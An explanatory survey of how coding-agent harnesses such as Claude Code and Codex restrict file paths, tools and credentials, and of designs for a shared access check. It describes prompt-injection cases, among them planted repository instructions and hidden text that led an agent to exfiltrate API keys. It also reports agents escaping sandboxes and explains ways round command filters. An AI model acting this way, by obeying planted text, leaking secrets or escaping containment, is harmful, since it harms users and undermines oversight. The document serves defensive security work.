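# Limiting what LLM agents can reach: file paths, tool permissions and secrets

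## What an agent can reach, and what it means to limit it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with software that acts on the model's output. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the programmer's own computer, where they can open files, start other programs, connect to remote machines and log in to services with saved passwords. Limiting an agent means deciding which of these actions to allow and building something that blocks the rest. Engineers have worked on the same task for ordinary programs since the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary dates from the 1960s and 1970s. They now disagree about how to apply this work to agents, above all whether one check should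 govern files, tools and passwords together or each needs its own controls.

### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows the Codex harness through a single request. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note of the current folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model returns a tool call to print the file using the shell tool, which runs command lines. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends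 the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool call and the turn ends.

The model only emits text, which has no effect on files or anything else unless the harness acts on it. The harness is therefore the first place where anyone can refuse an action. Tool output also becomes part of the next prompt, which is a weakness built into the loop because a sentence in a file can then influence the model's next choice much as a sentence from the user would.

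How much the harness can refuse depends on the kind of tool. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, distinguish built-in tools from the shell tool. The code of a built-in tool, such as one that reads or edits a file, is part of the harness, so the harness can check the path against its rules before opening anything. With the shell tool, the harness passes a line of text to the operating system, and the program named in that line runs its own code. Built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations, so agents use the shell for everything else. Many agents also call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for finding and using them. Codex can run its shell tool in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on what a process can reach. But Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which must provide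 their own guardrails. One agent may therefore reach the same file through a built-in tool, the shell or an MCP tool, each with different rules.

### Why the agent starts with everything its user has

An operating system decides most requests to open a file by looking at the account behind the program. When a developer starts an agent on a laptop, the harness runs under the developer's account, and so does each command that the harness starts. Unless something narrows that access, the agent can read the developer's login keys and old projects as easily as the code it is there to fix. Security engineers call this ambient authority: power that a program has because of whose account it runs under, without naming it in the request. (The main alternative is the object capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.)

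There are practical reasons for the default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that Claude Code has access to the user's files, shell and network because coding agents are of limited use without it. Zhong and colleagues give examples: programs read configuration files in the home folder, package managers write to shared directories, and people work across several folders at once. Having a harness does not remove any of this access. OpenAI's guide for corporate security officers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it.

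An agent should be able to reach only the part of its user's files that its task needs, which is a stricter limit than the classic rule for shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Its main requirement was that a program reach only the data and other programs authorised for the user it runs for. This rule was meant to keep users apart from one another, so an agent that opens its user's password file still complies with it, because the user may open that file.

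In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident can cause. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

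### A parser bug in a private repository

OpenAI's guide includes an example of what least privilege might mean for one job. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser (code that turns raw text into structured data) in a private repository, which holds a project's files and their history. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production. However, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test.

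In OpenAI's account, package and repository rules should block unsafe changes, and the agent should be able to propose a fix but not merge it. Egress controls, which limit the outside destinations that the agent's processes can send data to, help contain any attempt to make unsafe changes. The agent might still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm would not reach production.

Suppose, as an addition to OpenAI's case, that the repository also contains an environment file. Developers use such files, often named `.env`, to hold settings that a program reads when it starts. This one includes the password to the company's test database. Repairing a parser doesn't require the password, but some of the approved tests connect to the database and do need it. The right amount of access is therefore awkward to state even for this small job, because the test program must read the file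 but the model has no reason to see its contents.

OpenAI suggests judging a deployment partly by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. A colleague's review before the merge is one such decision. The review doesn't protect the password, because the agent could disclose it before any reviewer looks at the change.

### Paths, tools and secrets

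Most rules for agents cover paths, tools or secrets. A path rule covers a location. For example, it might let the agent write only inside the project folder. A tool rule covers an operation and its arguments, so it can let the agent run the test command but not merge into the production branch. A rule about secrets covers a piece of information, such as a password or an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service), wherever it appears.

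The `.env` file has a path, tools can read it, and it contains a secret, so a rule that addresses only one of these leaves gaps. A rule that allows access to the project folder also allows access to the file, because the file is inside that folder. Saltzer and Schroeder compared information under uniform protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. A stricter rule might stop the built-in reading tool from opening that path, but the shell tool can still print the file, and the test program normally opens it. Once the contents are in the prompt, restricting the path no longer protects them. The agent can send the password in a web request or include it in the text of the draft pull request. Whoever receives it may be able to log in to the database from another machine, where the laptop's file rules don't apply.

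*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven attacks on agents. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys from an environment file and send them to an attacker. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly allowed one network command to run without approval.

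A deleted source file may be restored from a backup, but a leaked credential "cannot be unread", as Zhong and colleagues point out. Changing a leaked password does not undo what somebody has already done with it. A yes-or-no rule on reading also suits secrets poorly. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs an API key to upload finished software to a server. Access control determines whether the agent gets the key, but it does not ensure that the agent sends the key only to that server.

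### Where the harm comes from

An agent can do damage through model error, prompt injection or user misuse. Anthropic divides the risks in nearly the same way, but its category of external attackers includes conventional attacks on the software around the model as well as prompt injection.

A model can misuse its access by mistake, without an attacker. In the parser case, it might print the `.env` file to find out why a test fails. Among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found one agent that searched the whole home directory for a file that was in the project, and another that deleted files instead of archiving them. Written instructions offer limited protection, partly because a harness condenses long sessions to save space and can drop the instructions when it does. Anthropic does not expect better models to remove the risk. They make fewer obvious mistakes,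 but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions, and Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, like the planted lines about the software package. User misuse includes deliberate harm, but also a developer telling the agent to skip an annoying check or to run a destructive command without understanding it. The two can overlap when a user passes on an attacker's instructions in good faith. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that included instructions to read cloud credentials and send them outside. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

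The choice of defence depends on the source of the harm. A filter that looks for instructions planted in files and web pages does not help when the model makes a mistake or when the user types the harmful instruction. A limit on which files a process can open applies regardless of why the process tries to open them. However, it prevents misuse by the user only if the user cannot turn it off, and on a personal laptop the user often can.

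### Policy, enforcement point and reference monitor

A policy is the set of written rules that say which actions to allow, which to refuse and which to send to a person. Anderson pictured it as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. For the parser job it might look like this:

| | Parser code | `.env` file | Test command | Pull request | Production branch |
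|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write | read, write | run | open | merge after review |
| Agent on this task | read, write | none | run | open draft | none |
| Test program | read | read | none | none | none |

The agent's row in the matrix follows least privilege. However, the agent edits code that the test program runs, so it could use the test program's access to obtain what is not permitted in its own row.

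An enforcement point is the place in a system where an action is allowed or blocked. Without one, a rule works only if the model follows it, as when a prompt instruction is the only thing keeping the model away from the `.env` file. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

Anderson's reference monitor is an enforcement point that checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that confinement lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for instance to read or write data. Treating the operating system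 as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A harness that checks only its built-in file tools has much the same defect, because its check doesn't cover what the model does through the shell.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Harnesses with a "don't ask again" button do this when they reuse a user's earlier answer. The user may have given that answer before the agent read planted text, and the same command can carry a different risk afterwards.

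Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has only a task in everyday language, which can change from one message to the next. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a project tracker, which requires write access to a single comment box, and then to summarise the issue, which requires only read access. By the second request, the agent's prompt may already contain untrusted text from the page, which could manipulate any attempt to work out the new permissions from that prompt.

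### Three meanings of "uniform"

People who call for uniform control over agents can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A team may want one written policy for paths, tools and secrets, so that a reviewer can read all the rules together and notice contradictions. Several programs may still apply those rules, and they may apply them differently. For example, the policy may close the `.env` file to the agent, and the built-in reading tool may refuse to open it, while the shell's sandbox allows access because somebody configured it to admit the whole project folder.

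People who limit an agent may want a shared check, a single decision procedure that the harness, the network filter and the code-hosting server each query before allowing or blocking an action. The alternative is separate filters, with different rules and code for files, commands, tools, network and secrets. A shared check that keeps a history could refuse an outgoing connection because the agent had opened the `.env` file a minute earlier. The check depends on every component querying it, and on how much each component reports about the action.

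Or they may want a single enforcement point that no action can bypass. For files on one machine, the operating system's kernel comes close. It can check a process's attempt to open a file whether the request began with a built-in tool or a test program, but it has no information about the task, such as the developer's request for a parser fix. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the general difficulty that rules become brittle when written at too low a level, such as clicks and keystrokes, and may lack a reliable means of enforcement when written at too high a level.

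Anderson planned to collect all access control functions "in one place", and could reasonably combine deciding and enforcing there because the data and programs were on one shared computer. The parser job spans several computers. The merge happens on a code-hosting server and the password opens a database elsewhere, so the laptop's operating system can block the connections but cannot control what another machine does with the same password. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which implies several enforcement points. Those points can still share a single policy and a single decision procedure. None of the three arrangements requires the same rule for every file, since a uniform check can give the agent access to the parser code while denying it access to the `.env` file.

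## How current agent products limit files, tools and credentials

Coding agents limit file access in three ways: policies on built-in tools, filters that check the text of each shell command against a list of patterns, and sandboxes for the processes those commands start. Most products offer at least two of these, and a rule written for one may have no effect on the others.

### Six products compared

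Zhong and colleagues tabulated the limits in six harnesses. The table below gives the defaults they found and the rules a user could add for built-in tools.

| Product | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Rules the user can add for built-in tools | Default shell filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | by path and tool | about 150 rules | off by default |
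| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, refuses to write | none | 120 rules | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | by path and tool | 10 rules | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | refuses | by tool | 75 rules | off by default |
| Cursor | allows | allows | best-effort blocklist | none | on, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | refuses | none | 122 rules | off by default |

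"On, with fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the product offers to run it again outside. Only Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default. Gemini CLI and Copilot blocked built-in tools from accessing files outside the project folder, but by default they ran shell commands without a sandbox. A command that passed the filter could therefore still open files anywhere in the user's account. Cursor's built-in tools could open files outside the project, and Cursor shipped without a shell filter, so the sandbox was its main limit. The number of filter rules is a poor measure of strictness because a rule may either allow or refuse a command.

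The study covers incidents up to March 2026, and part of the Codex row is already out of date because Codex users can now write their own path rules in the permission profiles described below. The main entry for Claude Code still holds, since the sandbox is off by default according to Anthropic's October 2026 sandbox documentation. Before version 2.1.324, turning the sandbox on also let sandboxed commands run without approval, but users now have to choose that separately. Anthropic's settings reference lists the new default, while its permissions page still listed the old one in late November.

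The entries for the other four products may also be out of date. In Claude Code's changelog, Anthropic (2026) lists three relevant changes between 30 October and 6 November. The company added a setting that stops the built-in editing tools from writing outside the working folders, made a broad rule denying an action override a session's more specific rule to ask first, and widened the rules that block MCP servers. The table is therefore a better guide to how much the products differ than to what a new installation does today.

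### How Claude Code reads a permission rule

A permission rule in Claude Code names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that begin with `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The user puts each rule in a deny, ask or allow list. Claude Code checks the lists in that order and applies the first rule that matches. A more specific rule gets no priority. In Anthropic's example, denying `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud tool, also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names exactly that command.

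No allow rule can override a deny rule, which makes denials easy to reason about. The drawback is that a user can't deny a whole family of commands and then allow one of them. Instead, the user has to deny the dangerous commands one by one.

In Claude Code, a deny rule with no pattern hides the tool from the model. If the rule has a pattern, the tool stays available and Claude Code refuses the calls that match. Instructions in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, a project's file of standing instructions, can't change these rules.

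Shell commands are harder to match because one line can contain several of them. Claude Code splits a line at the operators that join commands, such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. It runs the line without asking only if every part is allowed, for example by an allow rule or by its fixed list of read-only commands, which includes `ls` and `cat`. Permission to run `npm test` therefore doesn't extend to a second command attached to it. Claude Code refuses the whole line if any part matches a deny rule, even if that part is inside a loop or another command.

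Claude Code also applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules when a command starts by setting a variable, since some variables change which program runs. Deny rules match the command whatever variable it sets, but allow rules match only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones. Claude Code asks the user about any command that it can't parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

It also ignores certain wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. Programs that set up a development environment and then run a command inside it are not on the list of wrappers, so an allow rule such as `Bash(devbox run *)` approves any command that follows `devbox run`. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

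A redirection sends a command's output to a file or takes its input from one. Claude Code checks an output file against the rules for editing and an input file against the rules for reading, as if the model had used the built-in tools. A rule that allows `git commit` does not by itself allow the command's output to overwrite a file. Anthropic added the check for input files in version 2.1.257 and the one for `tee`, a program that copies its input into a file, in version 2.1.269.

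These rules all check the text of a command, so someone can get past them by starting the same program in a different form. Anthropic tells users that a Bash deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Which rules reach a running program

Suppose the developer in the parser example adds `Read(.env)` to the deny list. Claude Code's built-in tools can then no longer read, edit or write the environment file. Claude Code also makes what Anthropic calls a best-effort attempt to apply the rule to its search tools. In the shell, it blocks `cat .env` and the other file commands it recognises. The rule doesn't stop a program that opens the file itself, or a search through the whole folder that never names the file.

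The gap is partly convenient for this job, since the test program needs the password. But any script the agent writes can read the file the same way.

If the developer turns on the sandbox, the operating system enforces Claude Code's `Read` deny rules, along with its rules on editing and on which web domains the agent may fetch. The test program then can't open `.env` either, so the tests that need the database fail.

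The sandbox's own rules do not apply to the built-in tools. An entry in `denyRead`, the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, has no effect on the built-in reading tool, and a domain list in the sandbox settings doesn't limit the built-in web tool. A user who wants to block both built-in tools and running programs from a file should therefore write a permission rule and turn on the sandbox. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

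The matrix for the parser job gave the test program access to `.env` and the agent none. Claude Code can't express this directly, but its `excludedCommands` setting lets particular commands run outside the sandbox. The test program could then read the file and reach the database. It probably couldn't reach the database from inside the sandbox, where programs connect to the network through a proxy that most database drivers don't use. But an excluded command runs with the user's full access, and Anthropic warns that if it runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script first. The agent could then obtain the password through the test code, a weakness the matrix already had.

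Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read most of the computer, including files outside the project that hold login keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each file or environment variable (a setting that programs inherit from whatever started them). For each one, the user can choose `deny`, which hides it from sandboxed commands, or `mask`, which shows them a placeholder. With `mask`, the proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to approved destinations.

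Masking depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file instead of substituting a placeholder. Masking suits a web service key better than the parser job's database password, because a database driver that ignores the proxy would send the placeholder or fail to connect.

Some mistakes in permission rules are easy to miss. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Grep(docs/**)`, but the rule doesn't stop the search tool from looking in `docs`; the user has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. A single slash at the start of a path means the top of the disk in the sandbox settings, but in a permission rule it means a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule. Someone who puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal settings therefore protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration folder and leaves the project's `secrets`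 folder open.

### Codex permission profiles

Codex groups its rules into profiles instead of listing them by tool. A profile is a named set of file and network rules, and the user selects one for the commands that Codex runs on their machine. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes the feature as a beta, each path in a profile has one of three values. `read` lets commands open files and list folders, `write` also lets them create, change and delete files, and `deny` blocks both reading and writing. When two entries cover the same file, the one with the more specific path applies. If the paths are equally specific, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`.

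Many of these entries are relative to workspace roots, which are the folders open in the current session plus any that the profile adds, so one set of rules can serve several projects. OpenAI's main example makes each root writable, keeps the `.devcontainer` settings folder read-only, and denies access to every file that matches `**/*.env`. A user can write a profile from scratch or extend a built-in one. OpenAI recommends extending, because the built-in `:workspace` profile keeps Codex's own settings folder read-only and a profile written from scratch would not.

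For the parser job, the rule on environment files stops the agent's shell commands from printing the password. It also stops the test program, since both run in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a separate kind of rule for exceptions, which can let commands starting with given words run outside the sandbox. This has the same difficulty as Claude Code's excluded commands.

On Linux and Windows, Codex has to find the files that match a pattern like `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts, and the user may need to set how many folders deep it searches. OpenAI's example uses a depth of three. Matching files deeper than the limit would presumably remain readable, so the developer of a large repository has to choose between a slower start and a limit that might miss some files.

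Codex blocks network access unless the profile enables it. Access is then unrestricted by default, so OpenAI advises most users to list domains as well. A denied domain always overrides an allowed one, so a user can't reopen one address under a denied domain the way they can reopen one subfolder of a denied folder. Codex also blocks connections to the user's own machine and to private networks unless the profile allows them.

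Codex profiles don't combine with its older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally follows the older settings and ignores the default profile. Long-time users who write a new profile but leave that setting in another file may therefore have none of the new rules in force.

Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce a profile on a particular system. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead.

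### Tools from outside the harness

The file rules in both products don't apply to tools that the agent reaches through MCP, and neither does the Codex sandbox. If a Codex user denies access to `.env` in a profile, that doesn't stop an MCP server (a program that supplies such tools) from reading the file. Codex profiles also don't govern browser control or connections to other apps.

Claude Code's permission rules can cover MCP tools, but they mostly match them by name. The pattern `mcp__github__get_*` covers every tool on the `github` server whose name begins with `get_`. A deny rule can cover all MCP tools with `mcp__*`. An allow rule must name the server in full, which prevents users from approving tools from servers they haven't yet installed.

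Claude Code's rules give little control over what a permitted MCP tool may do. If an MCP rule in a settings file has a pattern in parentheses, Claude Code skips the rule. A user can therefore allow a tool that comments on a project tracker but can't use an allow rule to limit it to one issue, the narrow permission in Christodorescu and colleagues' example. A command-line option can refuse calls with a particular argument, but it can't grant permission on that basis. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so they can still read `.env` when the built-in tools and the shell can't. The remaining option is to control which servers Claude Code loads, which administrators can do with lists of allowed and blocked servers.

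### A closed folder with an open folder inside

Both companies document what happens when a user tries to block the agent from a folder but allow one subfolder. The result depends on which set of rules the user is writing.

In Claude Code, an allow rule can't open a subfolder of a denied folder, because Claude Code checks the deny list first. Users can write one kind of exception, a deny pattern that begins with an exclamation mark. If `Read(*.env)` is followed by `Read(!sample.env)` in the deny list of the same settings file, Claude Code blocks every `.env` file except `sample.env`. But such a pattern can't reopen anything inside a folder that another rule blocks as a whole. According to Anthropic, `secrets/public` stays blocked if `Read(secrets/**)` is followed by `Read(!secrets/public/**)`.

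When two path rules overlap in Codex, the more specific one applies. OpenAI's example sets `~/Documents` to `deny` and `~/Documents/codex` to `write`, so commands can read and change files in the subfolder but can't reach the rest of `~/Documents`.

Claude Code's sandbox settings have a `denyRead` list and an `allowRead` list, and published descriptions differ on which takes precedence. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave `allowRead` precedence over `denyRead`. The University of Vermont's guidance, updated at the end of August, still says "allowRead beats denyRead". Anthropic's current documentation gives precedence to the narrower path, whichever list it is in.

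Under both the older and current wording, a user can reopen a subfolder inside a denied folder, so Anthropic's standard example, which blocks the user's home folder and reopens the current project, works either way. The two versions differ when a folder is allowed and the user wants to block one file inside it, such as `.env` in the project. If `denyRead` names that file, it stays blocked under the current wording, but under the older wording allowing the project would expose it.

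| Rules | Folder denied, subfolder allowed | Folder allowed, file inside denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rules | subfolder closed | file closed |
| Codex profiles | subfolder open | file closed |
| Claude Code sandbox, current documentation | subfolder open | file closed |
| Claude Code sandbox, May 2026 wording | subfolder open | file open |

The difference was at least partly in the software as well as the wording. According to Anthropic's settings reference, before version 2.1.236, Claude Code on macOS allowed access to files that matched a wildcard in `denyRead` if a broader `allowRead` entry covered them. A pattern meant to protect every `.env` file would have failed in the folders where the agent was working.

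A user who misunderstands a rule can give the agent too little access or too much. Someone used to Codex who writes the equivalent permission rules in Claude Code will find the agent blocked from the subfolder, and may delete the whole denial to get on with the work. Someone used to Claude Code may assume that a denial of `~/Documents` in Codex is final, and so overlook a narrower entry, perhaps inherited from another profile, that lets the agent change files in a subfolder. A developer who relies on the Vermont guidance may think it pointless to add `.env` to `denyRead` in an open project, although the entry would now protect the file.

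Claude Code's two sets of rules can also conflict, so whether the agent can read a folder may depend on which tool it uses. With the sandbox on, Claude Code copies `Read(secrets/**)` from the deny rules into the sandbox's list. If the user then adds `secrets/public` to `allowRead`, a script running in the sandbox could probably read that subfolder, because the narrower path would take precedence, but the built-in reading tool still could not.

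### Rules that administrators set

The Vermont guidance concludes from the older wording that users can widen what the sandbox lets commands read. This is still true under the current rule, because a developer can add a narrower `allowRead` entry to their own settings. To prevent this, an organisation has to use managed settings, which an administrator deploys and which take precedence over the developer's own.

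Whether a developer can override a managed setting in Claude Code depends on the setting's type. Deny rules are the strictest. If any settings file denies a tool, no allow rule in another file can restore it, and the denial applies even in the mode that skips approval prompts. For on-off settings, such as whether the sandbox runs, Claude Code uses the administrator's value. But it combines lists from different files, so a developer can add to the administrator's list. Anthropic provides locks for some of these lists. One makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in developers' own settings files, and others limit readable paths, network domains or MCP servers to the administrator's entries. No lock covers the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can exempt a command even where the organisation requires sandboxing.

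Claude Code restricts permission rules that come with a downloaded project more than the developer's own. Deny and ask rules in a repository apply immediately, since they only restrict the agent. Allow rules normally take effect only after the developer accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. Without this step, an attacker could publish a repository with allow rules for the attacker's commands.

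Mods are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code and can answer permission questions. On a computer with no managed settings and no company login, a mod the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. With managed settings, the refusal holds by default, though the organisation can change this.

Administrators can deliver Claude Code's managed settings in several ways, including through Anthropic's web console, device-management software, or a file on each computer. Anthropic ranks these sources, and by default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked one that contains any policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. It shows no warning, although its `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. For example, if a security team puts a file of deny rules on every laptop and a colleague later uses the web console to choose a default model, the deny rules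 stop applying. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to tell Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is `requirements.toml`, a file in which an administrator can define profiles and list the ones users may select. Codex then refuses any profile not on the list, including built-in profiles and any that OpenAI adds later, so an update can't introduce a looser option without the administrator's approval. An ordinary configuration file for the organisation is weaker. In OpenAI's example, the organisation's file and the user's file each add a folder to the same profile, and Codex applies the profile's rules to both.

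Managed settings also have to reach the machine where the agent runs. A Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read the policy file on the developer's laptop, so the administrator has to set the session's policy in the web console.

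## The case for one shared check on every action

Adding `.env` to Claude Code's deny list stops the built-in reading tool from opening the file. An MCP server can still open it, and so can a test script unless the sandbox is on. Some security engineers would replace such separate rules with one shared check that decides whether to allow each action. They argue that every route to a resource needs a check, that separate filters become inconsistent over time and leave gaps, and that people can audit and test a single decision point.

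### The argument in its supporters' terms

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, applied to tools, means that every route needs a check. Microsoft argued for such a check in 2026 when it introduced the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. MCP has no built-in step that decides whether this agent may use this tool "with these arguments, at this time". Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, makes the check a rule: "Authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state." Under this rule, permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next.

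*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the check at the tool call because, according to the paper, an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. A program can also test a tool call exactly, unlike a model's reasoning, because the call has a name and typed arguments. Such tests work less well for the shell tool, whose single argument can start any program.

Claude Code offers some evidence that separate filters drift apart. Its permission rules and sandbox settings treat an allowed folder inside a blocked one differently, even though one company wrote both. Filters that agree about every file can also miss a dangerous combination of actions. OpenAI warns that an agent can leak sensitive data if it has access to that data and a tool that sends messages outside. Separate filters can miss this because the file filter checks only the read, the network filter checks only the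 send, and each action is permitted on its own.

Combinations of actions are a better reason for a shared check than drift, which a team could prevent by generating every filter's rules from one written policy. To catch a read followed by a send, some component has to know about both. Silverlock therefore calls for the components to share the current state of the task, and to use the same names for operations and resources so that comparing their records can reveal mismatches.

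The last premise is that people have to be able to inspect the rules. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy for MCP tools that keeps its access rules in a single policy file, which makes them "auditable, testable, and independent of the model or application code". Uppala compares this to a database that limits who can see which rows, instead of trusting each application to do so. OpenAI advises security teams to test whether "action gateways", the points where software observes access requests and enforces policy, make the decisions the teams expect.

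Such tests are useful only if the same request always gets the same answer. Microsoft argues that mature systems protect sensitive resources with "centralized, deterministic checks". When Microsoft relied on instructions in the prompt instead, 12 of the 45 adversarial requests in its test (26.67%) led to a policy violation.

Supporters conclude that every action should pass one check, but not all of them want a single component to do the blocking. Silverlock enforces rules at two points, the harness and the network, so a request that exploits a bug in the harness is still subject to the network's rules. Both points use the same task policy and state, and both must block actions if that shared part fails. OpenAI recommends gateways but warns that "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe".

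### One tool call from request to log entry

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a check of this kind that works with 14 agent frameworks. Suppose the agent in the parser example asks to read `.env`.

AEGIS intercepts the request by modifying the software library the agent uses to call its model, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the agent. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway.

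The gateway then extracts text from the arguments, including text nested inside lists and other structures, up to 32 levels deep and 10,000 strings. If the arguments exceed either limit, it treats the call as suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by nesting a harmful string more than 32 levels deep.

Rules also need a consistent description of the request, because the path to one file can be written in several ways. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) identifies each file by one standard form of its path, while AEGIS relies more on patterns that recognise the alternative spellings. As a further precaution, Silverlock has the component that handles the call write out the operation, the resource, the recipient and any other argument that affects its scope, then freeze that description. The shared check rules on the frozen description, and the component executes exactly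 what it specifies. Otherwise the system might approve one request and run another.

During the rule lookup, AEGIS compares the extracted text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack and sensitive data. Its list of sensitive files includes `.env`, so the agent's request would match. AEGIS gives more weight to the content of the arguments than to the tool's name, which stops a dangerous tool from passing under a harmless name. It also checks the call against policies the organisation has written.

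The gateway allows calls that it rates low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls for a person to review. During a hold, the agent makes no further tool or model calls. The library checks for the reviewer's answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. When no reviewer is involved, the whole process took a median of 8.3 milliseconds in a local test, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

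Finally, AEGIS writes a signed log entry that includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If somebody later edits a record, the fingerprints no longer match. Microsoft's toolkit chains its log in the same way. Silverlock's log would also identify the task, the person who started it, the resource and the outcome, and would distinguish reading data from changing or deleting it. The components that enforce the rules write the entries, because an attacker who can influence the model can also influence what it reports.

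This log can only cover calls that reached the gateway. AEGIS does not defend against a call made outside the modified library.

### Three kinds of rules

Designs for a shared check differ in what a rule can refer to and who writes it. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses attribute-based rules, which test properties of the agent, the tool and the request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control system whose central rules apply to every agent, whatever it is trying to do. Progent has programmable privilege rules, which list the tool calls that one task needs. These categories overlap, since SEAgent's rules use attributes and Luo and colleagues also describe AgentGuard as mandatory access control.

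| | AgentGuard | SEAgent | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rules refer to | agent's identity, tool, arguments, destination, session history | labels on tools, agents and databases, and the path information took | tool names and argument values |
| Who supplies them | people, through a form or a rule language | people write rules; a model proposes labels and people correct them | a model, from the user's task |
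| Role of earlier actions | rules can test the session's history | rules match a path through earlier calls | the model revises the rules after tool results |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | not reported | 39.1% without SEAgent, 0% with it | 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it |

AgentDojo is a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. The two teams' results come from separate tests, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of which design is safer.

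AgentGuard is the most centralised of the three. A small client inside each agent reports every tool call to a control server, which can apply written rules, consult a model or send the call to a person. One server can handle agents on many machines under "one policy view". For example, a company could require review whenever one of its coding agents sends data to an unfamiliar address after opening a credentials file. Luo and colleagues do not report how well AgentGuard stops attacks, so their argument for it is based on coverage and convenience.

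SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between the user, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive that is, and whether its output is private or unverified. One rule blocks a call that would change something important if information from an unverified outside source led to the call. Another rule stops an unverified agent from using sensitive tools, even indirectly, for example by getting a trusted agent to unlock a door.

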